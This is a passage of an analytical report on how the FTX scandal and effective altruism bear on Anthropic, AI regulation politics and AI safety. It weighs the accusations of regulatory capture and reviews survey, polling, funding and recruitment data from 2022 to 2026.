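Bankman-Fried and Amodei both asked for rules that their own companies could probably bear more easily than some competitors. Anthropic can afford expensive tests, and a limit on the speed of progress could help the leading companies stay ahead. Amodei acknowledged this in September, when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He has therefore not concealed this interest, although the claim about his motives requires that he did.

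It is harder to say whether that interest explains his position. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, before he had a company to protect. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also called for slower development in September. They are unlikely to want to help Anthropic win a monopoly, although a few leading companies could all benefit from rules that kept newcomers out. Sacks's warning about "regulatory capture" (rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain) fits that possibility better than the Council's word "monopoly". But not all the laws Anthropic has supported are suited to keeping newcomers out. The strictest duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

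The timing can support either side. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind after the incidents of summer 2026. By then Anthropic was also one of the leaders, so a slowdown would have hurt it less than it would have hurt a company that was behind.

Bankman-Fried's case is much clearer because he admitted that his public support for regulation was for show. He also paid for some of his political influence with stolen money, and nobody has accused Anthropic of that.

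The Council's comparison is most accurate about political spending. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was making its second $20 million gift of the year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Amodei's personal gift the same month. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and argues that they were copying the crypto industry. But its list of donors includes people on the other side, such as Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen, who both also back Trump. The crypto campaign the Center describes aimed to prevent strict regulation,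 so it more closely resembles the work of Anthropic's opponents.

### What Anthropic says about effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders deny that they belong to the effective altruism movement. In a 2025 interview with *Wired*, Daniela Amodei said of the movement, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member.

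These statements are hard to test, because people can share effective altruism's ideas and social circles without calling themselves effective altruists. They also omit Anthropic's early investors, Karnofsky's job at the company, and the researchers who, as Kahn reported in 2022, belonged to the movement or shared its beliefs about AI. Anthropic has had good reason to play down these ties since FTX failed, and even more reason since officials began using the movement's name as an insult.

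The critics exaggerate in the other direction when they treat the ties as proof of a common plan. Hostility to the movement is not confined to Trump's supporters. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor with money in an AI company who called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous". The White House eventually adopted part of Amodei's proposal. By mid-October, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside evaluators.

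### Critics who think the movement serves the AI industry

Trump's officials accuse effective altruism of holding AI back. Other critics use much of the same history to accuse it of helping AI companies.

*How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) belongs to the second group. Scharpf is a development economist whose organization makes affordable menstrual pads from banana fiber in Rwanda. She argues that effective altruists took their best ideas from economists such as Esther Duflo, Abhijit Banerjee and Michael Kremer, who had tested anti-poverty programs for years before the movement existed, and that rich people in technology then used those ideas to excuse reckless ways of making money. Her two examples are Bankman-Fried, who used the movement to justify a fraudulent business, and Anthropic, whose prospectus contains more than 90 pages of warnings,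 including one that its technology could threaten humanity.

The two examples are very different, because Bankman-Fried hid the risk from the people whose money he was using, while US law requires a prospectus to tell investors about risks. Scharpf has a stronger point in asking why a company should build something it considers so dangerous. Amodei's answer is that others will build it anyway, and that a careful company among the leaders can push its competitors to be careful too. A promise to give away a fortune does not affect whether that answer is right.

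In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues from within the debate about AI risk that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The essay appeared in the magazine *AI Frontiers*, which has also published *Suicidal Compassion* by Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction in the hope of filling the universe with blissful machines.

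Hendrycks's essay fits poorly with Strom's theory of a clan. Although FTX funded his organization early on, he now attacks the moral theory Bankman-Fried professed and accuses people at the leading AI companies of endangering humanity with it.

Some critics say the movement slows the AI industry down, while others say it serves the industry. These claims conflict, though the movement's members might do both at different times, by founding companies that speed AI up and then asking for rules that slow it down. Torres attacks them on similar grounds in a 2026 essay on Anthropic's listing. Bankman-Fried's fraud is not evidence of which effect is larger.

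### The events of 19 November 2026

Scharpf built her essay around two events that coincided on 19 November 2026. Anthropic, whose co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, began trading on the Nasdaq, which created a group of new billionaires. Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison. Williams's essay came out the same day.

Like Anthropic's founders, Bankman-Fried pledged to give away nearly all his wealth. His pledge was worth little because that wealth depended on a fraud. Anthropic's founders own publicly priced shares in a company with real products, but they too have so far promised much more than they have given.

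The publicity for *The Altruists* would not have helped viewers looking for an account of AI safety. *The Altruists Rewrites the FTX Collapse as an Implausible Dangerous Liaisons* (Berman, 2026) describes a bizarre retelling in which a toxic romance dooms the business. The complaints Roberts collected in *Fortune* are about how the series portrays people, and none concerns AI. In one scene Changpeng Zhao, the head of Binance, threatens to destroy FTX unless Bankman-Fried and Ellison join him in a criminal trading scheme. Nobody raised such a threat at the trial, and there is no evidence that the conversation took place. Viewers also objected that the series makes Ellison the mastermind of the accounting fraud, when the evidence in court pointed to Bankman-Fried. Constance Wang, FTX's former chief operating officer, wrote that the series felt like "someone else's story with our names attached".

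The lawyer Hailey Lennon wrote "Always follow the money" and concluded that the series' producers had made Bankman-Fried look innocent on purpose. Barack and Michelle Obama are among the executive producers, and Bankman-Fried publicly gave $39.8 million to Democratic candidates and allied groups in the 2022 elections.

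## What surveys, funding and recruitment show about the damage

Four days after FTX went bankrupt, Kahn warned that AI safety could lose donors and recruits if the scandal discredited effective altruism. Later surveys suggest the scandal did most of its damage inside the movement. Few other Americans knew enough about effective altruism to think less of it, and worry about AI has grown. There is much less evidence about the people whose opinions matter most to AI safety, such as machine-learning researchers and congressional staff.

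### Whether Americans connect effective altruism with FTX

Most of the evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works closely with the effective altruism movement and surveys its members. Its researchers have repeatedly found that very few people know what effective altruism is.

Simply asking people whether they have heard of effective altruism overstates how many have. In 2023 the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of 1,000 Americans were familiar with it. Rethink's *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* called this "exceptionally unlikely to be true". People may say they are familiar with it because they recognize the two words or don't want to seem ignorant. When Rethink later asked about "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term it had made up, 8% claimed to have heard of it.

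Rethink therefore applies extra checks, as it did in its first national survey, *How many people have heard of effective altruism*. In 2025, Rethink asked people to explain "effective altruism" in their own words. To pass the strictest check, they had to clearly describe one of the movement's main ideas or mention someone associated with it.

| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Passed the strictest check |
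|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the collapse | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | About 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | Less than 1% |

If the scandal had made the movement famous, these figures should have risen. In 2025, even someone who knew of effective altruism only through Bankman-Fried could have passed the check. Rethink concluded that awareness had not increased dramatically, but cautioned that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term.

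*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a summary of survey results from June 2023, reports that about 99% of people who did know the term did not mention FTX. Students were a little more likely to do so. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink's interviewers found 233 students who had encountered effective altruism, and 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried.

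These results probably understate the damage. The interviewers asked students what effective altruism meant and where they first heard of it. A student who learned about it in a philosophy class in 2021 and lost respect for it in 2022 would have had no reason to mention FTX. One reader of the summary suggested asking people directly whether they had a negative opinion of the movement and why.

In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey of about 5,600 adults, 65% to 70% of those who knew about effective altruism viewed it positively, and 20% to 28% viewed it negatively. Among people who passed the strictest check of whether they knew about the movement, those who had heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The scandal is an obvious explanation for the gap, but only about 1% of the sample, or 56 people, passed that check. Those who had heard of FTX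 may also follow technology or finance more closely, and could dislike effective altruism for other reasons.

Bankman-Fried is much better known than the movement, though awareness of him had fallen by 2025. That year, 20% of adults said they had heard of him and 16% said they had heard of FTX. Both figures were two or three points lower than in the summer of 2024, when Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults. The officials' attacks and the Netflix series came after the 2025 figures and may have reversed the decline.

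Rethink also described effective altruism's ideas to people who had never heard of the movement, and 57% liked them while 7% disliked them. Republicans were less favorable than Democrats (50% to 67%), and their support had fallen more than most groups' since 2024. The movement was therefore already less popular on the right before the Trump administration turned against it.

### Trust among the movement's members

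The scandal had a much clearer effect on effective altruists. *FTX community response survey results*, by Moss and Sleegers, covers 1,312 members who answered questions about FTX in December 2022. Their satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November.

The half-point average drop understates the change among people who lowered their scores, because it includes many whose views did not change. In a separate analysis of 951 members, 43% gave a lower score than before, 53% the same score and 4% a higher one. In addition, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures.

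Members mostly blamed people and institutions rather than ideas. The crisis gave 58% of them concerns about the movement's central organizations, but only 25% new concerns about its principles. Members who gave high priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less worried than others on every question about the crisis, although those causes had lost the most money. Morale therefore seems to have fallen least among the people most likely to support AI safety.

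*Updates on community health survey results*, by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, reports that average satisfaction fell further, from 6.99 shortly after the collapse to 6.77 among 398 members surveyed between December 2023 and January 2024. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also fallen. But these members remembered being even less satisfied after FTX failed, so the low point may have come between the two surveys. In 2024 a larger survey found an average of 7.11, close to the 7.16 recorded for 2022 as a whole.

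FTX was only one of several complaints by then. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, and 16% said the same of the movement's heavy focus on AI, extinction and the long-term future.

The surveys miss people who left. In December 2022, 38% of members said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism, and anyone who then cut all ties probably did not answer the next survey. Of those who did answer, 31% had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted the movement's projects or ideas. Dropping the name may have done little harm to AI safety, because researchers can work on the same problems without calling themselves effective altruists.

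### Public concern about AI

Polls about AI do not suggest that the scandal made the public dismiss the danger. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November with 1,989 adults, the figure was 43%. It was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

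Bankman-Fried's trial and sentencing took place during this decline but probably did not cause it, because so few Americans knew of his connection to AI safety. People may instead have become used to chatbots. YouGov reported that concern rose again during 2025.

The increase since 2023 has come from liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives might also have become more worried if Republican leaders had not dismissed the danger, but the figures cannot show whether attacks on effective altruism made any difference.

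Concern was high in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Politico's pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to the 63% that news reports quoted. Among 2024 voters, 60% of Trump's and 70% of Kamala Harris's gave one of these three answers.

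Other pollsters asked different questions and got very different figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

| Date | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
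| November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | The same | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | The same | 36% |
| May to June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could reasonably call that a moderate risk and still think extinction unlikely, so the jump from 27% to 63% in the last two rows does not mean that concern more than doubled over the summer. The summer's incidents with AI agents, which preceded the second poll, may also account for part of the difference.

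Forlini suggested that the administration's campaign against effective altruism had backfired, because worry about AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The evidence was the Politico poll, but Public First conducted it at about the time the Department of War posted its slogan, and a single poll cannot measure a change.

Later polls show that the worry persisted after the campaign. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast.

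Some of this worry is about harms other than extinction. The Quinnipiac researchers said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found growing worry about jobs.

### Whether the association changes people's minds

The best way to test the association's effect would be to show people the same warning about AI, tell a randomly chosen half that Bankman-Fried had funded the organization behind it, and compare how seriously the two groups took it. No such experiment appears to have been published.

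The closest study is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts asked people for the probability of an AI catastrophe, showed them one of several arguments about AI risk and asked again. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and participants lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them, even though many found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. A few paragraphs of text can therefore move people's estimates of AI risk in either direction, so a reminder of the fraud could plausibly move them too.

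In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Most respondents therefore did not share the critics' cynicism, although the question was about company leaders and did not mention Bankman-Fried.

Specialists are more likely to know who funds whom. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers distrusted an AI Impacts survey of AI experts because effective altruists had helped to pay for it. They suspected that the movement had influenced its questions about existential risk. This objection applies to effective altruist money in general, and critics like Gebru would have made it even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. The fraud may have made more people receptive to it.

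Policy circles may also have reacted more strongly than the public did. The June 2023 summary mentions claims that people working in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. It calls this plausible, but suggests that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much their colleagues cared about the movement's troubles.

### Money and recruits after 2022

The effective altruism movement recruited fewer people after the collapse. Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least 10% of their income, signed up new members in 2023 at a rate about 70% lower than the year before. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. But 80,000 Hours saw no comparable drop.

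Donors other than FTX reacted less strongly. Fundraisers said in 2023 that a couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding efforts to build the movement, a few were giving more to fill the gap, and most had changed little. The summary guessed that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. If so, AI safety organizations were better off than groups set up to recruit effective altruists. These reports are anecdotal and came mostly from fundraisers connected with Effective Ventures.

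By 2026 the movement had more money than ever. Giving What We Can's donations rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*. Giving What We Can's chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers, said it had taken "a hit from FTX" but had "more than recovered".

Much of the expected growth depends on Anthropic. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) reports that all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their fortunes and that the company has promised 5% of its shares to charity. At the listing valuation of about $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. Gizmodo cites analysts who expect the listing to increase American charitable giving by $15 billion a year. More than 60 current and former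 employees have also taken the 10% pledge, a small fraction of a workforce in the thousands.

These sums cover every cause, including global health, so it is unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety. Even a small part would far exceed the $32 million that the Future Fund is thought to have committed to the field. But the donors could change their minds, and the shares could lose value.

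Other signs suggest that AI safety grew quickly. The number of safety papers in Silva's sample kept rising long after FTX failed. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on safety. Some of them might otherwise have joined nonprofits, so these hires do not necessarily mean that more people entered the field.

### Why growth does not rule out harm

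OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Any comparison of AI safety before and after that month measures the effects of both events, and ChatGPT's were probably much larger. YouGov (2023) had tracked British views on threats to human survival for six years, and found that the share of people who named AI as a top threat rose by ten points in 2023. It linked the increase to programs like ChatGPT and to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

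The field could have grown quickly and still have been smaller than it would have been without the scandal. Suppose, for illustration, that the scandal prevented a fifth of the safety papers that researchers would otherwise have published in 2025. Without it, there would have been about 1,600 papers instead of the 1,282 that Silva counted. The actual figures would still show rapid growth, but not the 300 or so missing papers. They would also not show any students who read about Bankman-Fried in 2022 and chose another career.

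The pledges from Anthropic's founders are evidence that some existing supporters of effective altruism now have more to give, but not that the movement has regained its reputation or won back people it lost. The founders were interested in charity long before FTX failed, and the AI boom then made them extremely rich. As doctoral students, Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed which causes do the most good, according to KQED.

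Recruitment to effective altruism as a whole gives a better idea of the scandal's effect than recruitment to AI safety does, because many of the movement's causes, such as malaria, did not obviously benefit from ChatGPT. The fall in new pledges suggests that the scandal did real damage, but other explanations are hard to rule out. Publicity for MacAskill's book had raised interest in the movement in 2022, so some decline was likely anyway, and FTX's failure also removed money that had paid for outreach. AI safety may have suffered similar losses in late 2022 and early 2023, before new interest in AI more than made up for them.
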